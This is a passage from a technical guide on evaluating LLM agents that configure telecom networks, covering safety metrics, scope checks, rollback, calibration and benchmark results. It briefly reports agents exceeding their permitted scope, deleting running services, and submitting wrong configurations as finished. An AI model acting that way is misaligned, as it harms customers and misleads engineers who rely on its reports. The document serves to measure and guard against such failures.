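The simplest measure of an action is whether the network ends up as intended. In *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure this by the share of test cases that pass. A test might check, for example, that traffic takes the right route. They also compare the agent's commands with an expert's, but only to help explain failures. A run that passes every test counts as correct however unusual its commands, which is sensible because there are often several good ways to configure a network. However, the share can mislead when some tests matter more than others. An agent that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.9 even if the test it failed was an emergency call.

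A correct final state also gives no information about the states before it. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, a benchmark that runs agents' commands on emulated networks, therefore score safety separately:

$$\text{SAFE}_{\text{all}}(Q) = \mathbb{I}\Bigl(\forall t \in [1,T],\ s_t = \mathcal{E}\bigl(s_{t-1}, \hat{a}_{t-1}(\hat{\theta}_{t-1})\bigr) \wedge s_t \models \mathcal{C}_Q\Bigr)$$

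Here *Q* is the task and *T* is the number of actions. The network state $s_t$ results from executing the agent's action $\hat{a}_{t-1}$, with settings $\hat{\theta}_{t-1}$, on the previous state. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\mathcal{C}_Q$ is the set of constraints for the task. The function $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the whole statement is true and 0 otherwise. A run is safe only if every state satisfies the constraints, so one bad state out of fifty makes the run unsafe.

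For example, suppose the cell agent is moving coverage of a street from one cell to its neighbour. It has to tilt the neighbour's antenna up, to extend its reach, and the first cell's antenna down. Both orders lead to the same final state, but only tilting up first is safe. If the agent tilts down first, the street has no signal until the second change. That gap would last at least an hour, because the carrier doesn't allow a cell to be changed within an hour of its neighbour.

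The formula uses the network's state after each action, so it can miss a service that fails and recovers between two checks. A carrier therefore also needs to monitor its invariants continuously. A published safety score isn't always a rate of harm, so its definition is worth checking. In the routing tasks of Zhou and colleagues, for example, an agent loses marks for a configuration change that fails to solve the problem, even if the change did no damage. That is a reasonable penalty for careless changes.

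### Applying the same change twice

Automation often repeats commands, for instance when a reply gets lost or a scheduled job restores the approved configuration. A configuration is idempotent if applying it twice leaves the same correct state as applying it once.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives an example using OSPF, a protocol by which neighbouring routers exchange routes and send regular "hello" messages to confirm that they are still there. An agent's configuration starts OSPF, silences it on all of a router's interfaces, then reactivates it on the one that faces a neighbour. This works the first time the configuration is applied. The second time, the silencing command also silences the interface that is already in use, and the neighbour may miss hello messages and drop the connection before the next command reactivates it. Comparing the configuration with a correct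 copy would not reveal this problem, because the text is the same both times.

Twabi and colleagues score robustness by repeating the agent's commands on the finished network and checking again that every required property holds. They note that passing from this one starting state is necessary but doesn't prove that the commands are safe to repeat from every correct state. The check is also made after the network has settled, so it could miss a short interruption like the one in their example. A carrier also needs stepwise safety checks during the repetition.

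For the cell agent, a command to set the tilt to five degrees is idempotent, but one to increase the tilt by one degree is not. If the reply to the increase command gets lost and the software resends the command, the antenna moves two degrees, more than the permission allows. The carrier can remove this risk by offering the agent only commands that set the tilt to a specific value.

### Side effects and severity

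A repair can succeed and still damage something else. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that assigned incorrect addresses and broke working connections, and another that deleted a running part of a service. To catch these side effects, a carrier has to measure services that the agent wasn't trying to change. For the cell agent, this mainly means measuring dropped calls and traffic in neighbouring cells.

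The carrier's limit for harm was a doubling of the dropped-call rate for ten minutes, but this can happen by chance. A busy cell might handle 600 calls in ten minutes and normally drop six of them. If the drops are independent, chance alone will produce 12 or more in about 2% of ten-minute periods. At that rate, over 7,300 changes, the carrier would record about 147 harmful actions that the agent didn't cause, when its limit is one. The carrier can instead use the doubling as an alarm and count a harmful action only after comparing the cell with similar unchanged cells and with the same hour in earlier weeks. In a cell with only ten calls in ten minutes, even a real doubling would be undetectable, so quiet cells need longer periods or test calls.

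Harmful actions also differ in size. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the breach is, with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. Their safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99, but most carriers would much prefer the first. The severity weights are also too close together for networks, where a core failure can cause 30,000 times as many lost user-minutes as a bad antenna tilt. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Lost user-minutes show that difference better than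 a three-point severity scale.

### Commands outside the permission

An action is out of scope if the permission doesn't cover its tool, setting, place or time. The cell agent would exceed its scope by changing a cell's transmit power or by tilting an antenna at a hospital. Bilal and colleagues count attempted and executed violations separately and set a hard target of zero.

Counting attempted violations separately from executed ones is useful because a good gate can hide bad behaviour by the agent. Suppose the agent makes 600 changes in a month and the gate refuses another 12 commands as out of scope. Nothing forbidden reached the network, but only because of the gate, and a gap in it could have let some of those commands through. The carrier should tolerate no executed violations. It can be somewhat more lenient about attempts if an engineer examines each one, since the cause may be an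 outdated list of cells.

The data should come from the gate's log and the equipment's own record of commands, not from the agent's account of its work. Checking the final state isn't enough either. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that in *τ-bench*, their benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent can process a return without the customer's required confirmation and still get full marks, because the database ends up as expected.

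This problem is smaller in newer models, but it remains. Rabanser and colleagues found far fewer violations among recent models on τ-bench tasks with rules that included a ban on unauthorised changes. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers warn that even a few can do serious damage.

Scope measures also miss mistakes inside the permission, such as a one-degree tilt in the wrong direction.

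### Recovery after an error

Some harmful changes will pass every check, so the carrier has to know how well the agent and its software recover. A count of rollbacks is ambiguous because it rises both when the agent proposes worse changes and when the software gets better at catching them. Bilal and colleagues instead report four quantities: the share of harmful changes that trigger a rollback, the share of healthy changes that trigger one by mistake, the share of rollbacks that finish, and the time from trigger to recovery. In their worked example, a team runs 20 harmful and 20 healthy changes in a test environment. Eighteen of the harmful changes and two of the healthy ones trigger a rollback, so the first two rates are 90% and 10%.

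Those rates would be impractical for the cell agent. At 20 changes a day, a false-rollback rate of 10% means an average of two needless rollbacks a day. Under the carrier's rules, the agent loses write access after two rollbacks in a day, which would happen on about 61% of days. At a 1% rate, it would still happen about six times a year. A slower trigger would use data from more calls and so make fewer mistakes, but it would leave customers with a bad setting for longer.

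An evaluation should also measure how an agent responds to its own errors, because it may make things worse while trying to fix them. Twabi and colleagues look for this in the sequence of commands. They flag a loop when an agent issues the same command at least four times in a row, and a "destructive spiral" when at least three of any five consecutive commands are destructive. Both patterns are easy to detect in a trace, but these checks will miss an agent that slowly does damage with a different reasonable-looking command each time.

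### Knowing when to stop

Two agents can each succeed on 90% of tasks, yet only one may be a plausible candidate to act alone. Suppose that one agent escalates every problem it can't solve, meaning that it hands the problem to an engineer with the evidence it has collected, while the other makes a wrong change. At 20 tasks a day, the first sends engineers two problems a day, and the second makes 730 wrong changes a year. If only one in 100 of those changes is harmful and no gate stops it, the second agent causes about seven harmful actions a year against a budget of one. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

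Escalation has a cost, because the fault continues until an engineer is free. An agent could also avoid all errors by never doing anything. The carrier should therefore measure justified abstention, which means declining to conclude or act when the evidence is insufficient or the permission doesn't cover the case. Bilal and colleagues propose

$$\text{StopScore} = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{insufficient evidence}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{sufficient evidence})$$

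An agent could be tested on 100 past incidents, 50 of them with a necessary type of data removed, and scored by subtracting the share of complete cases in which it stops from the share of incomplete ones. An agent that stops in 42 of the incomplete cases and 6 of the complete ones scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. One that stops in all 50 incomplete cases and 14 complete ones also scores 0.72, but it makes more work for engineers, while the first agent guesses in eight cases where it should stop. A carrier therefore needs both rates, and people have to decide which cases have enough evidence before they see what the agent did.

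An agent can also state how confident it is, and the carrier can send low-confidence proposals to a person. This works only if the numbers mean something. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the proposals to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

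The evaluator groups *N* proposals by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group *b*, and weights that gap by the number of proposals in the group, $n_b$.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding what to escalate. Suppose an agent gives 95% confidence to 80 proposals, of which 76 are right, and 60% to another 20, of which 12 are right. A second agent gives 88% to all 100 and gets 88 right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the first agent's confidence helps identify the bad proposals. The second lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and the first agent scores 0.086 and the second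 0.106.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks. They asked agents for their confidence after each task. A carrier needs a confidence estimate before the change, when the agent hasn't yet seen the result, so it should collect and test that estimate separately. Even then, stated confidence is too coarse to enforce the harm budget, because checking that "99.9% sure" is accurate takes thousands of cases.

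### Success over repeated runs

Because an agent can behave differently each time, one success may be luck. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If a task runs *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, its pass^2, the estimated chance that two runs both succeed, is 15/28, or 54%. Pass@k is instead the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. It suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that works, but it is the wrong measure for an agent whose every attempt reaches the network.

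If each run independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is 77%, and the chance of twenty is 36%. The cell agent makes twenty changes a day, so if it were right 95% of the time, it would have an error-free day only about one day in three.

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that an agent always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%. Its pass^20 is 95%, but it still has only a 36% chance of getting through a day of 20 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. This agent is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the carrier can find the hard tasks and exclude them from the permission. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but on only about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure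 would have been about 2%, so the model was far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

*SEATauBench* (2026) separates consistency from ability by dividing the rate of success in all three runs by the rate in a single run. The ratio is 1 for the agent that fails the same hard tasks each time and 0.90 for the one with scattered failures. Such ratios shouldn't be used alone, because an agent that repeats its mistakes is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary their order, which matters in a network when only one order is safe. They also found large differences in how well models handle reworded instructions. A carrier can test this by rewriting the same ticket in several engineers' styles.

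### Measures of benefit

Carriers buy agents to save time and work, so they track time to repair, tickets closed and the share of incidents handled automatically. All three measures can improve even as rare harms increase.

Suppose an agent with wider access than the cell agent handles 7,300 incidents a year and cuts the average repair from two hours to 30 minutes. One of its repairs causes a core failure that affects 2 million customers for 300 minutes. The average time to repair rises only from 30 minutes to 30.04, because the average gives every incident equal weight, however many customers it affects. If each of the other repairs saves 100 customers 90 minutes of disruption, the agent prevents about 66 million user-minutes of disruption in the year, while the one failure causes 600 million.

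The count of tickets closed can make a worse agent look better, because an agent that causes small problems and then fixes them closes more tickets than one that causes none. An agent can also close tickets without solving the problem, so the carrier should subtract those that customers or engineers reopen. The share of incidents automated is the riskiest of the three measures to use as a target, because every justified escalation lowers it. A team with a target of 90% will be under pressure to let the agent guess when it should escalate.

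Time to repair also depends on which event ends the measurement. Bilal and colleagues distinguish the time to an approved plan from the time to a verified repair. A carrier that reports only the first can make its repairs look much faster than they are for its customers.

Measures of benefit, such as repair speed, still belong in the decision, because slow repairs also harm customers and an agent with no benefit isn't worth any risk. But a carrier should not average them with safety. Bilal and colleagues treat policy violations as a hard constraint that better accuracy can't offset, and Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. The carrier should first reject any agent that breaks a hard limit, then compare the remaining ones on benefit.

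### Measures for the cell agent

In the table, the zero target for violations comes from Bilal and colleagues, the rule that every state must satisfy the constraints comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the threshold for loops comes from Twabi and colleagues. All the other thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Definition for the cell agent | Data source | Hard limit or quantity to improve |
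|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of real faults found; share of healthy cells reported as faulty | Past cases that engineers have reviewed | Improve: above 90%; below 5% |
| Root cause | A real cause is the agent's first suggestion | The same cases | Improve: above 85% |
| Final state | The tilt is as intended and the original problem is gone | Exported settings, performance counters | Improve: above 95% |
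| Stepwise safety | Emergency calls stay reachable and no area loses its last signal, at every step | Test calls, coverage data, continuous monitoring | Hard limit: no breach |
| Harmful actions | Dropped calls double for ten minutes in the changed cell or a neighbour, and comparison with unchanged cells confirms the cause | Performance counters, engineers' review | Hard limit: 1 in 7,300 changes |
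| Scope, executed | Commands outside the permission that reach the network | Equipment's command logs | Hard limit: zero |
| Scope, attempted | Commands outside the permission that the gate refuses | Gate's log | Improve towards zero; examine each one |
| Idempotency | Sending a change twice leaves the same tilt, with no interruption | Test equipment | Hard limit: every type of command passes |
| Rollback | Share of harmful changes reversed; share of healthy changes reversed by mistake | Deliberate faults in tests, rollback tool's log | Hard limit: at least 95% reversed. Improve: mistakes below 0.1% |
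| Loops | The same command four times in a row | Agent's trace | Hard limit: stop the run |
| Justified escalation | Share of cases escalated when evidence is missing, and when it is sufficient | Past cases with data removed | Hard limit: at least 95% when missing. Improve: below 10% when sufficient |
| Confidence | Brier score of confidence stated before the change | Agent's trace, reviewed outcomes | Improve: below 0.05 |
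| Consistency | pass^5 on the same task, including reworded tickets | Repeated offline runs | Improve: above 90% |
| Benefit | Time to verified repair; tickets closed and not reopened | Ticket system, performance counters | Improve, once every hard limit holds |

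## Testing offline: question sets and emulated networks

An offline test keeps the agent away from the production network, so its mistakes harm nobody and the team can repeat the test as often as it likes. Such tests range from exam questions to software copies of a whole network, and a good score means something different in each. Bilal and colleagues describe a practical benchmark as an environment with five parts:

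$$\mathcal{B} = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}, \Pi, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data the agent can observe, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools it can call, $\Pi$ the policies and approval rules, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions it may take, and $\mathcal{M}$ the measures. They argue that a test without tools and policies measures only the quality of the agent's explanation. A carrier can check which of the five parts a test includes and claim only what those parts support. The table lists the main types of test from least to most realistic.

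| Type of test | What the agent does | What a good score supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answers written questions | The model knows the terms and standards | Whether it can find out what is wrong with a particular cell |
| Recorded incident | Searches saved logs and measurements for a cause | It can diagnose faults from data that somebody chose to save | What its own change would have done |
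| Diagnosis in an emulated network | Queries a running network that contains a fault | It can choose its own checks and find faults of the kinds included | Whether its repairs are safe |
| Changes in an emulated network | Sends commands and sees their effects | It can make these kinds of change without breaking the properties tested | Whether the production network would react in the same way |

### Questions and recorded incidents

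The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, publishes the Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks. One, TeleQnA, has 10,000 multiple-choice questions on telecoms standards and research. In TeleLogs, a model has to find the cause of a fault from 5G network data, and in TeleYAML it has to turn a request in ordinary language into a configuration. Bilal and colleagues also mention TeleEval-OS, whose 13 tasks cover the handling of tickets from creation to closure.

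Question sets are quick and inexpensive to run, so they are useful for shortening a long list of models. A bad score is more informative than a good one. A model that doesn't know what antenna tilt does is unlikely to choose a good tilt, but one that knows can still query the wrong cell. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. If each question has four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

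Published tests become less useful over time because their answers can end up in a model's training data. Twabi and colleagues object to benchmarks that publish reference configurations for this reason, since a model may score well on them and still fail on an unfamiliar network. Tests can also become too easy to show whether a new model is better than its predecessor. Zhou and colleagues list a score of 100% on NetConfEval, an older benchmark for translating specifications into configurations.

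Scoring agents by how closely their configurations match a reference text can rank them in the wrong order. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' changes against a reference configuration and also tested whether the resulting networks worked. DeepSeek V4 Flash has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. With this mode off, it matched the reference slightly better (F1 of 0.759, compared with 0.739 with it on) but completed only 65.6% of the tasks, compared with 79.4%. The small model Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.508 and completed 4.6%. A half-correct configuration is of little use when one wrong address can stop two routers from exchanging routes.

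Recorded incidents are a harder test because the agent has to find the relevant facts itself. Bilal and colleagues describe OpenRCA as containing 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best agent in OpenRCA's published results solved only a small fraction of the complete cases. Those results come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are poor evidence of what current models can do.

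A recording shows only the effects of actions that were actually taken. Suppose the carrier replays an evening when an engineer tilted one antenna down by a degree and the dropped calls stopped. If the cell agent proposes tilting the neighbouring antenna up instead, the recording can't show whether that would have worked. Marking the proposal wrong because it differs from the engineer's fix could penalise a better idea.

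Recordings are also often tidier than real operations, where tickets may name the wrong site and manuals may describe equipment that has since been replaced. Bilal and colleagues warn that benchmarks with only clean, authoritative incident descriptions are likely to overstate how much autonomy is safe.

### One fault, from injection to score

An emulated network consists of software copies of routers, switches and hosts that run real protocols and accept real commands but serve no customers. The agent can run commands that nobody anticipated and still get a response. NIKA, the benchmark from *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, uses such networks to test diagnosis. It has 54 types of fault, including broken links, crashed hosts, misconfigurations, overloads and attacks. Combining these faults with five kinds of network, most in several sizes, gives 640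 incidents.

One of its faults is incast, in which many computers send data to the same destination at once and the queue in front of it overflows. A test of this fault runs as follows:

1. The developer picks the incident and the place where it will happen, for example interface eth0 on device s1. NIKA stores the device, the interface and the cause as the correct answer.
2. The platform starts a data-centre network in an emulator, turns on the measurement tools and generates ordinary background traffic.
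3. It injects the fault by making all the other machines send traffic to the chosen device.
4. The agent receives its task and a set of more than 30 tools, with which it can test connections, read counters and capture packets. An access policy can restrict it to certain devices, as a carrier might do in production.
5. The agent investigates. The signs of incast are growing queues, dropped packets and data that senders have to transmit again. At each tool call, the platform logs the request and the reply, and saves the true state of the network at that moment.
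6. The agent writes a report, then converts it into fixed answers on whether there is a fault, where it is and what caused it.
7. A program compares these answers with the stored ones. It also reports any delay or packet loss during the investigation, since diagnosis can itself disturb a network.

If the agent missed the incast, a reviewer can use the saved network states to see whether the queue was already full when the agent checked it, or whether the agent checked too early.

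NIKA's developers tested three models on 150 of the incidents. They ran each model twice and chose the faulty devices at random each time.

| Model | Fault detected | Fault located | Root cause found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 176 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 243 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 359 seconds |

These results are from 2025, so a carrier would have to rerun the test to learn how a current model performs. Even when GPT-5 located the fault correctly, it found the right cause at most about 80% of the time (55.3 divided by 68.7). An agent with these scores could help an engineer decide where to look, but if it acted on its own diagnoses, it would start from a wrong or missing cause in nearly half of all incidents.

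GPT-5's detection score of 89.0% is the share of real faults it noticed. The score doesn't measure false alarms, because the developers built the test incidents from NIKA's list of faults.

GPT-5 was much better at faults with obvious symptoms, locating 97% of link failures but only 58% of overloads. Its explanations for faults with subtler symptoms tended to be vague, such as "link unstable", even when the counters showed corrupted data or overflowing queues. In NIKA's tests on small, medium and large networks, which had on average 11, 27 and 101 nodes, detection stayed fairly stable as the networks grew, but the agents became worse at locating faults and finding causes. Results from a ten-node laboratory are therefore likely to overstate how well an agent would perform on a carrier's network with thousands of devices.

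NIKA didn't score repairs. Its developers plan to add Batfish, a program that analyses configurations, so that agents can check a proposed repair against a model of the network before applying it. Until someone has tested an agent's repairs, a high score on NIKA justifies letting the agent do read-only work and perhaps propose changes, but not make them.

### Generating enough tasks

Experts take a long time to write test cases. Zhou and colleagues note that some recent benchmarks had fewer than 300 questions after months of work, so they wrote NetArena to generate questions automatically. For planning tasks, the program picks a starting network and executes a random series of operations on it, such as adding a switch. The resulting network is the correct answer, and a template turns the starting point and the goal into a written request. For repair tasks, the program breaks a working network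 without revealing the fault, and the agent must restore it. Any repair that restores service counts as correct.

A generator for the cell agent could work much the same way. It would take a simulated district with good coverage, tilt one antenna too far, and give the agent a ticket about dropped calls.

Large test sets make it easier to tell agents apart. Zhou and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for a success rate as

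$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of tasks passed and $N$ is the number of tasks. Suppose one agent behaves safely in 40% of tasks and another in 45%. With 150 tasks, each interval extends about 8 points either way, so they overlap for about two-thirds of their width. With 2,000 tasks, each extends about 2 points, and the intervals separate.

Small test sets also hid differences between agents in the experiments, which tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in three applications: planning data-centre capacity, repairing routes and fixing the access rules between cloud services. On 150 of the cloud tasks, one GPT-4o agent and one Qwen agent had similar rates of correctness and safety. On 2,000 tasks, the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe than the Qwen agent. A carrier that had stopped at 150 tasks might have chosen the GPT-4o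 agent without knowing this. Larger test sets reduced the overlap between agents' confidence intervals from as much as 85% to zero across the three applications.

The agents also failed in different ways. In the cloud tasks, those built on GPT-4o often made unsafe repairs, while others frequently did nothing even when a safe repair existed. These failures need different safeguards, because a gate that blocks unsafe repairs won't get a passive agent to make safe ones.

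Average correctness was 24%, and even the best agent scored below 60%, but both underlying models date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The argument for large test sets holds however good the models are, and it is stronger when agents differ only in rare failures.

A narrow interval can still give false confidence, because it describes performance only on tasks from one generator. Results on 5,000 variations of a few types of task are little evidence of how an agent will handle a type that the generator lacks. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on planning tasks of medium difficulty, it got every medium task right but failed on the hardest ones. A model trained on all three levels of difficulty scored above 96% on each. If a supplier trained its agent on a public generator, the agent's score on that generator may therefore be a poor guide to how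 it will do on a carrier's own tasks.

Liu and colleagues also criticise NetArena's realism. They write that its routing tasks have the agent configure a single router with a few simple subnets, using ordinary Linux commands. Engineers usually configure several routers at once, with commands specific to each vendor, and a change on one router can break a connection on another.

### Changing the configuration

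When an agent configures a network, its early mistakes become part of the problem it has to solve. A test that scores a single answer can't show how the agent deals with them. Twabi and colleagues make this criticism of NetConfBench, which was proposed in a 2025 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. NetConfBench runs an agent's output in an emulator but allows only one attempt. The later evaluation framework by Cui, Liu and colleagues is closer to what a carrier needs because it scores how the network behaves, using a pass rate over test cases.

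Twabi and colleagues' benchmark, NetAgentBench, lets the agent work for up to 100 turns or 30 minutes. It has five tasks at three levels of difficulty, modelled on professional certifications. The basic task is to set up a simple routing protocol on four routers. The intermediate tasks are to configure and troubleshoot OSPF, and the expert tasks involve BGP, the protocol carriers use to exchange routes. The researchers ran each of four models 75 times in all.

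GPT-5 did best, completely succeeding in 24.0% of runs. It succeeded in 60% of runs on the basic task, but in only 13.3% at the intermediate level (OSPF) and 16.7% at the expert level (BGP). The last two figures differ by about one run, which is too small a difference to show that BGP was easier than OSPF. The other three models almost never succeeded beyond the basic task.

NetAgentBench's overall score makes these results look better than they are. It averages three measures: the share of required properties that hold at the end, whether the agent's commands can safely be repeated, and the share of commands that are valid. An agent that sends only valid commands and achieves nothing therefore scores 0.33. GPT-5's average score was 0.508, about twice its success rate.

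The benchmark's "meltdown" rate is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 had the highest, at 38.7% of runs, and Llama 3.3 the lowest, at 21.3%, but Llama 3.3 stopped after an average of 3.6 turns, too early for most bad patterns to develop. The rate also combines destructive spirals with any run that has ten diagnostic commands in a row. A carrier should count these separately, because ten diagnostic commands may just be caution, while three deletions in five commands could cut off a town.

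NetConfArena is more realistic in one important respect, because Liu and colleagues run vendors' own router software in the emulator. The agent must use the vendor's commands and gets the error messages an engineer would get. It can read configurations, apply changes, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle and submit its work. After it submits or reaches 20 turns, a program runs tests that the agent has never seen. The researchers made five versions of each of 96 task templates, with different addresses and other details, and gave all 480 tasks to four models, once with thinking mode on and once with it off.

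| Model and mode | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed | Submitted as finished, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 46% | 9.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 73% | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking on | 93% | 79.4% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking off | 96% | 85.2% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking on | 86% | 73.8% | 9.8% |

The last column is probably the most useful one for a carrier. In its best setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a wrong configuration as finished in about 16 of 480 tasks. At 20 tasks a day, that rate would mean four or five wrong configurations a week without any warning. The model also left the network correct in about 58 tasks without submitting. Those runs are less worrying, although an agent that can't detect when it has finished may keep changing the network.

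DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on NetConfArena in thinking mode because it sometimes sent several actions at once, and the benchmark accepts only one per turn. It received an error and then submitted the task without configuring anything. This failure has little to do with networks, and different surrounding software might have prevented it by executing the first action or explaining the error better. Bilal and colleagues caution that results should be attributed to the whole system, including its tools and instructions, unless an experiment separates the parts. A carrier that buys a model for its benchmark score and connects it to different tools is therefore using an untested system.

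Liu and colleagues read failed runs to find out what went wrong. Some agents lacked knowledge of a protocol and used a method from a different one. Others kept checking the network until they ran out of turns, or gave up after an unexpected message. For a carrier, the most troubling failures were those where an agent ignored details it had been given. In one, the agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own scheme. The new addresses were consistent with each other, so a reviewer might have missed the error, but a gate that compared them with the request would have detected the mismatch.

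Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly prohibited something. They acknowledge that an agent can pass every test and still leak routes or break a connection that the task didn't mention. The 85.2% therefore measures how often the agent did what it was asked to do, and the share of runs that also had no side effects could be lower.

GPT-5 scored 24.0% on NetAgentBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85.2% on NetConfArena, but the difference doesn't establish progress between models because the tasks, router software, time limits and tools were all different. Finding out which model is better would require running both on the same tasks.

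### Building a carrier's own suite

Public benchmarks can help a carrier reject weak agents, but none of those above requires an agent to change an antenna's tilt, follow the carrier's own rules or work from the carrier's badly written tickets. The carrier needs its own test suite to justify giving an agent a permission. The process below uses the cell agent as an example, and all its figures are invented.

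**The test network should copy the relevant parts of the live one.** The carrier should choose real districts, including awkward ones such as a valley with a single cell, and test at several sizes. For agents that configure routers, it should run the same version of the vendor's software as the production network. Router emulators don't model radio signals, so the cell agent needs a radio simulator that predicts coverage and dropped calls from antenna settings. The agent should reach the simulator through the same tools, instructions and gate that it would use in production. The team should also record the agent's proposals before they reach the gate, because otherwise an unsafe agent will look safe when the gate blocks its mistakes.

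**Past faults can become test cases.** Each case has a starting network, a fault, a ticket, and tests that a program can run at the end. Liu and colleagues use an LLM to draft cases from manuals and tutorials, and people then review the drafts. Scripts build each network, apply a known solution and confirm that the tests pass. A carrier can do the same with its old tickets, but it should also check that the tests fail on the faulty network before any repair and after a plausible but wrong repair. Otherwise, a test that always passes could go unnoticed.

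**Test for side effects in every case.** Bilal and colleagues define four properties that cover most questions about where traffic goes:

- Traffic from one place can reach another.
- Traffic that must never reach a place doesn't.
- Traffic that must pass through a particular point, such as a firewall, does so.
- No traffic goes round in a loop.

The carrier should write its permanent rules in this form and check them throughout every case, whatever the ticket is about. The cell agent's suite would also check emergency calls and coverage after each change. These checks address the main gap in NetConfArena's tests, but they can only find the kinds of harm that someone thought to include.

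**The suite should include cases in which the right response is to do nothing or ask.** Some networks should be healthy, as in FaulT-Bench. For example, a crowd leaving a stadium can make a cell look faulty for half an hour, and the agent should leave the cell's antenna alone. Other cases should have missing or misleading evidence, such as an outdated manual or a ticket that names the wrong cell. Running the same case with correct and incorrect evidence shows how much the error matters. The suite should also include ambiguous requests. Bilal and colleagues suggest that when two different changes both pass all the checks but send some traffic along different paths, the agent must ask which one the engineer wants. A carrier can use this condition to find ambiguous requests for its suite, and then score whether the agent asks.

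**Generate variants.** A program can change the addresses, cell names, traffic levels and wording of each case while keeping the numbers consistent. This makes memorised answers less useful. It doesn't create new kinds of problem, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own variants. The carrier should therefore report the number of original scenarios as well as the number of cases. Here is a possible suite for the cell agent:

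| Group | Scenarios | Variants of each | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past faults that a tilt change fixed | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Past faults with another cause, such as a damaged cable | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Healthy cells with a misleading symptom | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Missing, old or false evidence | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Requests outside the permission, or ambiguous ones | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 140 | | 1,400 |

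If the agent passes 90% of the 1,400 cases, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives an interval of about 1.6 points either way, assuming the cases are independent. If the agent always passes or fails all ten variants of a scenario together, the suite has only 140 independent results, and the interval widens to about 5 points either way. The correct interval is probably between these two, and the carrier can estimate it from how often variants of the same scenario give different results.

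The carrier might keep 28 of the 140 scenarios secret for testing and use the rest for development. It has to hold out whole scenarios with all their variants, because an agent tuned on nine versions of a fault will probably recognise the tenth. The supplier and the engineers who write the agent's instructions shouldn't see the held-out scenarios. The cell agent can also search old tickets, and the ticket for a past fault usually contains its solution, so the team must remove the tickets for every test case from the search results, along with later reports that mention them.

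The team should set the pass marks before running the suite, and run each case several times. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving safety failures as counts as well as rates, and reporting results separately by type of change, severity, model version and missing data. A carrier that reads "two unsafe proposals in 4,200 runs, both on cells with a failed neighbour" knows which cells to exclude, which it couldn't learn from "99.95% safe".

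When an agent fails a secret case, its developers will want to see the case to find out why. It can then no longer serve as an independent test, so the team should move it to the development set and replace it with a more recent incident. Otherwise, the carrier's scores will rise with every release, partly because its engineers have learned the test cases.

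## Where offline scores stop predicting live behaviour

An agent can pass every case in a carrier's test suite and still do badly on the production network, because the suite contains only the conditions its designers thought to include. Some of the missing conditions make the live job much harder, and the best-documented of these is a network with no faults.

### When nothing is wrong

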